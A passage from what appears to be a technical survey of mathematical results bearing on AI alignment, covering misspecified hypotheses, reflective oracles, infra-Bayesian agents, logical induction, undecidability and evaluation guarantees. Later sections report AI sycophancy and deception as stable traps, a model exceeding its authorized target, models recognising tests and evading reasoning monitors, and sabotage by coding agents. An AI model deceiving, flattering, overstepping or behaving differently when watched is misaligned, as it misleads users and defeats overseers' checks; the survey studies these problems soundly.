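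The data leaves the learner worse off. Its estimate of the chance of harm starts at 0.55, the average of its two hypotheses, and ends close to 0.3. If it acts whenever its estimate is below 0.4, it refuses at first but acts after seeing the data.

In cases like this, a Bayesian learner settles on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Here that is the rate of 0.3, with a divergence of 0.087, compared with 0.223 for 0.8. KL divergence doesn't measure which mistake is more dangerous. If the true rate were above about 0.56, the same learner would settle on 0.8 and be too cautious.

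Bayes' rule can't reveal the problem because it only compares the hypotheses with each other. A separate check of how well a hypothesis fits the data could reveal it. If the rate were 0.3, only about one in 45,000 runs of 100 observations would contain 50 or more harmful outcomes.

A larger hypothesis class also helps. If the learner considered rates at intervals of 0.1, it would end up less than 0.1 from the truth. But a single fixed rate is easy to cover. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that describing the physical world exactly as an MDP would take an astronomical number of states, and that the world involves far more computation than any agent inside it could carry out. They add that realistic approximations tend to work in some regions and fail in others, so a bound that needs the model to be nearly right everywhere is little help.

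### A world with other learners in it

Realizability is even harder to satisfy when the environment contains other learners. In the game of matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin. Alice wins if the sides match and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose each assumes that the other shows heads with some fixed probability, and tries to learn it. Alice should then show whichever side Bob has shown more often. This strategy depends on Bob's past moves, so it isn't in the class of strategies that Bob considers. Bob's strategy is missing from Alice's class for the same reason. They could add these strategies to the class, but then the best response might change to another strategy that the class doesn't include.

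Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players of a known repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium if each assigns positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. This condition is called a "grain of truth". The grain of truth problem is to find a broad class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players who expect the others to use strategies from that class.

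Small classes with this property are easy to find. In one of Kalai and Lehrer's examples, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, every strategy cooperates until a planned round or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. A player who expects the other to start defecting in round 20 does best to start in round 19, which is also a strategy in the class. But the players have to know the game, and they can't consider an opponent who forgives a defection.

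An agent can cause the same difficulty by itself, since a full description of the world includes the agent. If it predicts its own next action and then does the opposite, no definite prediction can be right. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, note that realizability requires an agent to be more expressive than its environment. An agent doesn't meet this requirement when its environment contains agents that are as powerful as itself or run similar code, such as when two copies of a language model negotiate with each other.

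### Reflective oracles

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program couldn't answer on its own. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. If the question is whether a program outputs "heads" with probability above p, the oracle answers yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below p, and it may answer at random when the two are equal.

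The random answers avoid the contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to output "heads", then outputs "tails" if the answer is yes and "heads" if it is no. A fixed answer of yes or no would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs "heads" half the time, and either answer is allowed. The oracle also assigns probabilities to the outputs of programs that would otherwise run forever.

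Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used reflective oracles in 2016 to solve a version of the grain of truth problem for unknown games. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) gives fuller proofs and adds a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Its class of strategies contains every strategy that a randomized program can carry out with the oracle's help, including all computable strategies. A best response to uncertainty over the whole class is also in the class.

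In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with these beliefs end up playing much as in an approximate Nash equilibrium. In an unknown game, they may never explore enough to learn what they need, because they think exploring is too dangerous. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which a player draws a hypothesis from its posterior, acts optimally for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. With this method, for any ε above zero, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of the best response approaches 1.

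This is compatible with two earlier impossibility results that seem to conflict with it. John Nachbar proved that, in many repeated games, no class can meet four conditions that each look reasonable. The new class does not meet the condition that every randomized strategy have a deterministic counterpart that always takes actions the randomized one might take. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that shifting the payoffs by small random real numbers almost surely prevents rational players from learning to predict each other. In matching pennies, a player randomizes only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value, and a random shift breaks the tie. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this by considering only computable games, for which the oracle can make the two values exactly equal.

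However, nobody can run these strategies exactly. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the right answer, but there is no general way to tell how close the current guess is. All the players must also share one oracle, even though many exist. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Meulemans and colleagues use the same construction for agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. Kosoy and Pathak still describe the search for a general and natural class as open.

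### Competing with a class of strategies

Agnostic guarantees don't assume that the class contains the truth. They ensure only that a learner does nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the class. The learner that considers two rates of harm already has such a guarantee. The first inequality in this section holds for any hypothesis in the class, true or false, so the learner's total surprise exceeds that of the better hypothesis by at most ln 2, or about 0.7. The learner is still wrong about the harm, because the better hypothesis is wrong too.

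Agnostic learning also takes a lot of computation or data. Kosoy and Pathak cite classification problems that are easy for a computer when the class contains the truth and intractable when it may not. In reinforcement learning, agnostic learning usually requires too much data even with unlimited computation.

Another problem arises when the environment reacts to the learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the other player cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. An agent that always defects has no regret in the usual sense, because defecting gave it a higher reward in every round than cooperating would have. Yet if it had cooperated from the start, both players could have kept cooperating. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) calls this kind of no-regret target "modest" because it considers only what a different action would have earned in that round.

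### Hypotheses that leave some facts open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, keeps the assumption of a true hypothesis but lets hypotheses be incomplete. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single distribution. In the simplest version, it is a credal set, which is nonempty, closed (includes its boundary), and convex (includes every mixture of its members). For example, "the chance of harm is between 0.4 and 0.6" describes a credal set. This hypothesis is true whether the chance is always 0.5 or varies within those limits for reasons the learner will never understand.

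Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its arm's movements fairly well, but its hypotheses about people can only narrow down what they might do, especially since people may react to what the robot did earlier.

A robust bandit is a simple decision problem of this kind. A learner repeatedly chooses among actions, known as arms. An adversary chooses a true hypothesis h at the start and doesn't reveal it. In each round the learner picks an arm x, the adversary picks any distribution P from the credal set h(x), and the learner sees an outcome drawn from P and receives a reward r. The learner can count on an arm's worst-case value,

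v(x) = min E_P[r] over all P in h(x)

Let V be the highest v(x) of any arm. The regret after T rounds is

R = T × V − E[total reward]

A good learner's average regret per round approaches zero whatever the true hypothesis and whatever the adversary does.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) includes a test problem that shows how much this guarantees. The first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The second arm has the higher worst case, so V is 0.4, and an agent that always picks it can expect a total reward of at least 40 over 100 rounds. If the true probabilities are 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second, the agent's expected total is 30 lower than if it had always picked the first arm, but its regret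 by this definition is zero.

Realizability becomes easy to satisfy, because the hypothesis that anything can happen is always true. That hypothesis alone guarantees only the worst possible reward, but a learner with low regret does about as well as the most informative true hypothesis in the class guarantees. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually as the true hypotheses rule out less, rather than failing abruptly. If developers think their intervals may be off by up to 0.05, they can widen each by 0.05 at both ends, which lowers the guarantee in this example from 0.4 to 0.35 per round. They still need a reason to believe that the error is no larger than 0.05.

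### Which robust bandits a computer can solve

Kosoy's 2024 paper proved regret bounds for a large class of robust bandits, and Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to reinforcement learning, but neither provided an efficient algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak's October 2026 paper provides one for the case where arms are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another. Both balls may have many dimensions, and the reward is a linear function of both the arm and the outcome. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome of an arm must satisfy. A further condition rules out equations whose solutions only touch the edge of the outcome ball.

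The algorithm maintains an ellipsoid as its estimate of which average outcomes are possible. It plays the arm with the best worst-case outcome, where outcomes outside the ellipsoid are penalized rather than ruled out. If the observed outcomes fall too far outside the ellipsoid, the algorithm enlarges it and chooses again. The learner never learns about things the adversary doesn't do, but these never reduce its reward.

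The number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of T. Regret grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so a run 100 times as long has about a tenth of the regret per round. No algorithm's regret can grow more slowly than √T in the worst case. The original proof gave a bound of T^(2/3), and the language model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T.

Slightly wider cases are NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can solve all of them in polynomial time unless P equals NP. The problem becomes hard if the outcomes fill a simplex instead of a ball, which is a natural case because the probability distributions over any finite list of outcomes form a simplex. It also becomes hard if the arms fill a general polytope, a shape with flat faces, or if the equations take a somewhat more general form. In all three cases, finding the best arm is hard even for someone who already knows the true hypothesis.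 Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding that arm is easy but learning is hard.

NP-hardness is a worst-case result, so fast methods might still work on problems in practice. But it means developers can't assume the computation will stay manageable when they replace a precise hypothesis with a partial one.

### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for small problems in which the state doesn't change. When an observation rules out some possible futures, the agent records what those futures would have been worth, which keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start. When each hypothesis was a single distribution, the agent behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

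On the problem with two intervals, the agent always chose the second arm, and its worst case was better than that of the Bayesian agents it was compared with. Those agents were set up to be certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. The researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

The agent also faced Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 points in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave an open box containing 1 point. Taking only the closed box is worth more on average if the predictor is right more than 55 percent of the time, and the agent switched strategies at that threshold. Its designers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

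The most informative test had two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of a 1,000-point loss. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was the 0.7 arm, but planned for the worst case about whether the world was risky.

| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Bayesian prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
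|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's because it kept choosing the arm with the lower reward. Whether the extra regret is acceptable depends on how bad and how likely the catastrophe is.

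This experiment doesn't test what happens when the hypothesis class omits the truth, because the Bayesian with the wrong prior still gave the risky worlds a probability of 1 percent. That agent could learn the truth too late, since a single loss of 1,000 points reveals a risky world only after the damage is done. A positive prior guarantees eventual learning but doesn't limit the harm done before then. Aryal and colleagues also note that their hypothesis spaces are small and that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

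### Can a wrong model of the world make bad behaviour stable?

An agent's mistaken beliefs affect what it does, which affects the data it learns from. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that this loop can explain why language models persistently flatter users, make things up and deceive. They borrow the Berk–Nash equilibrium from economics, in which an agent's action is the best choice under whichever of the agent's hypotheses best fits the data that action produces.

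In one model of sycophancy, an agent can agree with a mistaken user or correct them. The agent assumes that if agreement wins approval with probability θ, correction wins it with probability 1 − θ. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.6 for agreement and 0.8 for correction. An agent that always agrees sees 60 percent approval, infers that θ is 0.6, and concludes that correction would win approval only 40 percent of the time, so it goes on agreeing. An agent that always corrects sees 80 percent approval and goes on correcting, so both habits are stable even though correction wins more approval.

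If the agent agrees a fraction q of the time, the best-fitting value is

θ = 0.6q + 0.2(1 − q)

This is above one half only if q is above 0.75. An agent that had to correct the user in more than a quarter of its answers would therefore escape the trap. Without that requirement, honesty is the only lasting outcome if the user approves of correction more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. If the user approves of each less than half the time, the agent keeps switching, because taking either action makes the other look better.

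In their model of deception, deceiving successfully is worth 100, getting caught is worth -100, and honesty is worth 10, so deception has the higher expected value when the chance of getting caught is below 45 percent. If an agent's prior gives zero probability to every chance above 10 percent, including the true one, the agent will keep deceiving even if it gets caught every time.

The theorems are sound, but they apply to a trained system only if it has such a restricted model. Xu and colleagues assume this rather than showing it in a network. They tested six language models in runs of 50 steps, showing each model its last 10 choices and their results. In the sycophancy test, the models were reliably honest only where the theory predicts it, and they switched between actions most often when both usually failed. A simpler explanation is that the models repeated what had just worked and dropped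 what had just failed, which would produce much the same pattern without any model of what users want.

The deception test is weaker evidence because the researchers supplied the belief that the theorem needs. They used system prompts to make the agents overconfident, and these agents deceived nearly all the time even when detection was almost certain. The test does show that a prompt can outweigh the evidence that follows it.

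Neither experiment changed the models' weights, so the results provide little evidence about whether training creates such traps. Xu and colleagues nonetheless call these failures "structural necessities" and conclude that safety depends on an agent's priors rather than the size of its rewards. A better test would take a sycophantic model and train it until its behaviour settled, rewarding correction somewhat more often than agreement. If the model stayed sycophantic after trying both actions many times, that would be evidence of a trap.

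## Unlimited computation and logical omniscience

An agent whose hypotheses include the truth still needs computation to work out what each hypothesis predicts. Many theorems put no limit on this computation. For example, the original proof about debate lets both sides count primes of any size.

### AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. At each step AIXI takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward. It predicts percepts with a weighted average over environments:

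ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

Here ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) is the probability that environment ν responds to actions a₁…aₜ with percepts e₁…eₜ. The sum covers every environment that a program can simulate, and simpler environments get larger weights w(ν). AIXI looks ahead through every possible sequence of actions and percepts and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

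The cleaning robot considered only two rates at which people might press its button, so it could never learn that they press it on Fridays. AIXI's average includes the Friday rule and every other rule a program can follow. But no computer can run AIXI, because computing the average would require knowing which programs keep producing output, which no algorithm can determine in general.

AIXI also assumes that the agent sits outside its environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons. Nothing that happens in the environment can change the procedure AIXI uses to choose actions. An AIXI robot could learn that its rewards stop after someone hits it with a hammer, but it could not consider that the blow might damage the program that picks its actions.

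### Putting AIXI inside its environment

The most direct way to remove this separation is to let one set of rules explain both the actions and the percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI and analyze it in an environment where each percept copies the action before it. Ordinary AIXI learns this whatever actions it takes, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses. Joint AIXI can fail to learn it, because for some sequences of actions it repeatedly starts doubting again that the next percept will be a copy, and the probability it gives to the whole run of copies falls to zero.

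Joint AIXI weights its hypotheses by how well they predict actions as well as percepts. In the sequences on which it fails, no program can generate the actions, so no hypothesis describes the whole history. AIXI's own choices are also harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class. An agent that tries to model itself this way therefore loses realizability.

The failure is partly technical, because some of the programs stop producing output and the average's probabilities for the next symbol can then add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to total 1 lets joint AIXI learn the copying rule and every other deterministic environment, though Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this works when the environment is random. Their proof of failure also assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. Joint AIXI would choose its own, and nobody knows whether it would pick a sequence that prevents it from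 learning. So the result shows that AIXI's learning guarantee depends on the separation between agent and environment, but it doesn't show that an agent without that separation would learn badly.

Reflective oracles restore realizability by including the agent's own behaviour among its hypotheses. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) proves that a predictor built on them learns partial patterns, such as copying, even when nothing computable generates the rest of the data. These agents still have unlimited computation, and Wyeth and Hutter find it unclear how such an agent would treat an opportunity to improve itself. AIXI and its variants are best read as definitions of ideal behaviour. Researchers can compare a real agent with these definitions, but the definitions don't predict what it will do.

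### Why probability theory requires logical omniscience

A logically omniscient reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The ordinary rules of probability require this of anyone who follows them. One rule is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, since any statement implies a mathematical truth. So even a reasoner that has never calculated the digit must be as sure of the claim as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, that reasoner must give it a probability of zero.

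A perfect Bayesian that has read a program's code and knows the input already knows the output. Theorems about such reasoners don't cover coding agents that run tests because they aren't sure their code works.

The usual defence of these rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) points out that only a reasoner that knows every logical fact is safe from all such bets. A reasoner who gives the digit a 10 percent chance of being a 7 should be willing to sell, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it is not a 7. Someone who has calculated the digit and found a 3 can buy these tickets at a guaranteed profit.

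No computer can be logically omniscient about arithmetic, no matter how large the network or how long the training run. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) considers probabilities that give 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. These probabilities aren't even definable in the language of arithmetic, because the definition would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. The most natural weaker version, based on what can be proved instead of what is true, is definable but still not computable.

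### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction replaces the requirement of perfect consistency with one that a computer can meet. The reasoner only has to ensure that no bettor with limited computation can win an unlimited amount from it.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe this as a market. A slow process, such as a program that searches for proofs, publishes more theorems each day. The reasoner's probability for a sentence is the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the reasoner must buy and sell at that price. A trader is a program that chooses its trades based on the prices so far. It must compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

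A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains don't. Its possible losses and gains on a given day depend on what its shares would be worth in each world the published theorems haven't ruled out. Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents and a trader buys one a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day forever. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit.

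Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this criterion. Their algorithm lists all the efficient traders, gives each a budget to limit its debts, and combines them into one trading firm, giving less weight to traders further down the list. Each day it searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most a tiny amount, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The firm's total gains therefore always stay below a fixed limit. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so none can.

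Such prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly. One example is the sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents." If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy it, but at 50 cents or more it is false and they should sell. The algorithm therefore requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then have a price in between at which it does neither.

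### What follows from the criterion

To prove that a logical inductor has a good property, one describes a trader that would profit if the property were missing. If the price of a sentence swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60, so prices must converge. If a sentence cost 30 cents and its negation 50 cents, a trader could buy both for 80 cents and be sure of getting a dollar back, without knowing what the sentence means. The two prices must therefore add up to a dollar in the limit.

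A logical inductor also learns patterns long before anyone can check them. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but take 2ⁿ days to run on input n, which is about 3 billion years for n = 40. The statement "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down. If the price of the nth statement kept dropping below 90 cents on day n, a trader could buy a share each time it had the money, wait for the program to finish, and gain at least 10 cents. So the price on day n must approach a dollar as n grows. If nobody can efficiently predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

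*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a use for logical inductors in games between agents that can read each other's code. An agent might cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, but until it finds a proof, it has no estimate of whether the other will cooperate. A logical inductor would give it a probability in the meantime.

### Running time and waiting time

Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time of logical inductors "abysmal". They give no formula for it because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices. The algorithm has to consider every combination of truth values that the published theorems allow, and 100 unrelated sentences have about 10³⁰ such combinations. A better design could reduce the running time only to a limited extent, because no logical inductor can run in polynomial time. If one did, an efficient trader could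 compute each day's price for the self-referring sentence in advance and always bet on the winning side.

The guarantees are asymptotic because the criterion forbids only unlimited losses. One could replace a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense, and it would still be a logical inductor. No program can calculate how long to wait for good prices. Such a program would give, for each sentence and each margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of a dollar if the sentence is provable. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below a dollar, so for a small enough margin, the price would be outside the margin at some point after that day. One could then find out whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking for such a price, and no algorithm can do that.

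Logical induction therefore offers a target by showing that a computable reasoner can be unsure about mathematics in a sensible way. Garrabrant and colleagues expect it to replace omniscient reasoners in theoretical models of agents. They compare it with Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which nobody can run but which combines many experts in a way that is now common in machine learning. The theorem doesn't predict how accurate a language model's probabilities will be after a minute of reasoning about a program.

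### Is alignment undecidable?

Impossibility results can yield predictions about systems that people could build, because a trained system cannot do anything that no algorithm can do. Under Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Melo, Máximo and colleagues conclude in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned.

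For any program P, we can build an agent that runs P for n steps when it receives request number n. The agent does something harmful if P has finished by then, and answers helpfully otherwise. It is therefore safe on every request exactly when P never finishes. A checker that could correctly determine whether each agent is safe could also determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

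This rules out a checker that always gives an answer and is right about every possible agent, but not one that is right about some agents and answers "don't know" about the rest. Programmers routinely prove that particular programs finish, although no algorithm can decide this for all programs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adds, from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that some safe systems can't be proved safe within a given formal framework. Developers can still choose a safe system that does have a proof.

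The same paper notes that its argument from Rice's theorem covers behaviour over infinitely many inputs. A language model that reads at most 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Given a way to recognize harmful outputs, a computer could in principle check the model's output on every input, so whether the model ever produces a harmful one is decidable. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, which Rice's theorem doesn't address.

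Melo and colleagues recommend building alignment into a system's architecture instead of testing arbitrary models afterwards, and they want the architecture to guarantee that the system halts. Halting after each request isn't enough, since the agent built from P answers every request. A fixed limit on the number and length of requests would make the question decidable. Developers can also restrict what a system does without analysing all of it. If a simple filter allows only ten actions, they can prove that the system takes no others, however complicated the rest of it is. They still have to judge whether those ten actions are safe and whether the system can get around the filter.

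### Lower bounds for agents with unlimited computation

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication alignment requires. A group of N agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages about M objectives. They finish when, with high probability, their estimates for each objective are within ε of each other. The agents are rational and have unlimited computation. Even so, in the worst case the number of bits they exchange grows at least in proportion to

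M × N² × log(1/ε)

If the AI systems only have to agree with the people and not with each other, the dependence on N is closer to linear.

A simpler case shows where such a bound comes from. An owner has 1,000 unrelated preferences, each a number between 0 and 1, and an assistant needs to know every one to within 0.001. Each number takes about 9 bits, because 500 intervals of width 0.002 cover the range, so the owner has to send about 9,000 bits. The assistant can't make up for missing bits with more computation, because nothing it already knows determines the owner's preferences.

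The bound also holds for agents with limited computation, since they can do no better than agents with unlimited computation. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, the published version of Nayebi's paper, stresses that no amount of computing power or rationality avoids the overhead once there are enough objectives or agents. It also shows that for agents that have limited computation and learn by sampling, the overhead can grow exponentially with the number of possible world states.

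However, the theorem proves only that some objectives, inputs and priors require this much communication to reach agreement, and its proof constructs them. If the owner's 1,000 preferences all follow from a single number that the assistant knows how to use, 9 bits are enough. Human values may have a lot of this kind of structure.

A bound of nine thousand bits is also small, about a kilobyte, or less than a page of plain text. The bound becomes prohibitively large when the number of objectives is enormous, for instance if every state of the world needs its own objective. A world with 100 independent yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ states. The theorem applies to any system that faces one of these problems, but applying it to human values requires evidence that they are similarly unstructured. Nayebi recommends aligning systems to small sets of values and concentrating on the situations that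 matter most for safety.

In an online discussion of the result, a commenter suggested that pretraining might make this requirement easier to meet. Human values could be complicated and still be almost entirely deducible from the text a model has read, so developers would only need to point the model to them. Nayebi replied that a pointer is an index into a large set of possibilities, and that narrowing this set during pretraining uses the same bits. The commenter agreed but said that some bits are much easier to obtain than others, since 30 trillion tokens of text hold about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store.

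Pretraining doesn't escape the bound, which counts every bit regardless of its source, but the bound doesn't measure how hard each bit is to obtain. If pretraining left only 1,000 candidates for what people value, developers could pick out the right one with 10 more bits. They would still need to know which candidate was right, and the pretraining text would have to contain enough information to narrow the candidates to those 1,000.

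## Data drawn from one fixed distribution

To predict a model's future behaviour from its current behaviour, developers need an assumption that connects the two, because they cannot work out by computation alone what people will ask it to do next month. The usual assumption is that the data are i.i.d., meaning that test cases and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution.

### From a test score to a guarantee

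Suppose developers test a model on 300 tasks and it never misbehaves. If it misbehaved on 1 percent of such tasks, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The developers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent. When the model fails some of its n tests, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured rate is off by more than t:

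P(|measured rate − true rate| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

With 10,000 tests, the chance of an error above 2 percentage points is less than 0.1 percent. As with the tests on held-back requirements, this holds for any model, as long as developers don't use the results to choose or adjust it.

If the 300 tasks are rewordings of one task, they aren't independent, and developers may learn little more from them than from a single test. If users bring different kinds of tasks, the limit of 1 percent doesn't apply to those tasks.

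OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. How far this improvement carries over to a customer's servers depends on how closely the customer's tasks resemble those in the test.

### Adding a term for distance

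One can weaken the assumption by allowing the two distributions to differ by a limited amount. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Since "the model fails" is an event,

deployment failure rate ≤ test failure rate + total variation distance

Suppose 1 percent of test tasks involve tools and the rest are chat, while 30 percent of real tasks involve tools. If the distributions are otherwise the same, the total variation distance between them is 0.29. A model that fails 1 percent of the tests could fail up to 30 percent of real tasks, which happens if it fails every tool task and no chat tasks.

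Research on domain adaptation, the use of models on data unlike their training data, provides tighter bounds. These bounds count only the differences between distributions that could affect how models of the chosen type compare. But they also include the lowest combined error that any one such model could achieve on both distributions, and nobody can calculate that error without correct answers for the deployment data.

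The distance is also hard to measure. Developers can't sample future use, and samples of past use are of limited help. Suppose two samples of a million prompts were drawn from the same distribution, in which 10³⁰ prompts were equally likely. The samples would almost certainly have no prompts in common, so comparing them prompt by prompt would suggest a distance of 1, the maximum, when the true distance is 0.

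Showing that two distributions are far apart is easier than showing that they are close. If a classifier can tell test prompts from real ones with 90 percent accuracy on an equal mix, the total variation distance is at least 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. If the classifier can't tell them apart, the distance may still be large, because a better classifier might succeed.

Majumdar (2026) proves in *The Relativity of AGI* that, under a definition with fixed performance thresholds, even arbitrarily small shifts in the distribution of tasks can make a system stop qualifying as an artificial general intelligence. This is compatible with the bound above, since a system that only just meets a threshold needs very few extra failures to miss it. A shift can also be large in total variation but small by other measures. For example, if users reword every prompt slightly, the new prompts may have no overlap with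 the old ones.

### Models that recognize tests

A model may be able to tell tests from real use. Suppose it misbehaves in 10 percent of the cases it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it guesses correctly nine times out of ten in both settings, it misbehaves in 1 percent of tests and 9 percent of real cases. More tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 1 percent rate.

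The news site Forkast reports that the safety organization Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Transformer, which covers AI policy, quotes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment. Apollo is right, because although a model's test scores will be accurate if it behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, no one can tell from the scores alone whether it does.

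Discarding the samples that show awareness doesn't solve the problem. About 589 of the 1,000 samples would remain. If the model misbehaved in none of them and they were i.i.d. draws from real use, its true rate of misbehaviour would be below about 0.5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But a model can recognize a test without saying so, and the tests that don't arouse suspicion may differ from real use in other ways.

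OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as revised six days after publication, acknowledges that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI also tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment on internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. Tests built from real traffic should be harder for a model to recognize as tests and closer to real use, though here that means only use inside OpenAI.

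The problem remained in the next version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes findings from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Developers who look for awareness in a model's written reasoning will find it harder to measure if the model can keep things out of that reasoning.

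### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods use past cases to give a guarantee about the next one without modelling the distribution the cases come from. They assume exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the past and new cases is equally likely. I.i.d. data are exchangeable.

Suppose developers want a monitor to catch at least 95 percent of sabotage by a coding agent. They collect 99 examples of sabotage, record the monitor's suspicion score for each, and flag any future run that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest example. If a new act of sabotage is exchangeable with the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses the new act only if its score is among the lowest five, which has a 5 percent chance of happening. This holds even if the monitor is bad, though a bad monitor will also flag many innocent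 runs.

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, use this idea to decide who should receive a treatment, such as a drug or a conversation with a chatbot. Their method ensures that the next person has at most a chosen probability α of receiving the treatment and doing worse than they would have without it. Researchers never see how the same person does both with and without treatment, so the method relies on observable stand-ins for harm. For example, if there are only two possible outcomes, someone who does well after treatment can't have been harmed by it.

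The guarantee limits harm as a share of the whole population, so it can be weak for the people treated. If α is 5 percent and the rule treats 10 percent of people, it could harm half of those it treats.

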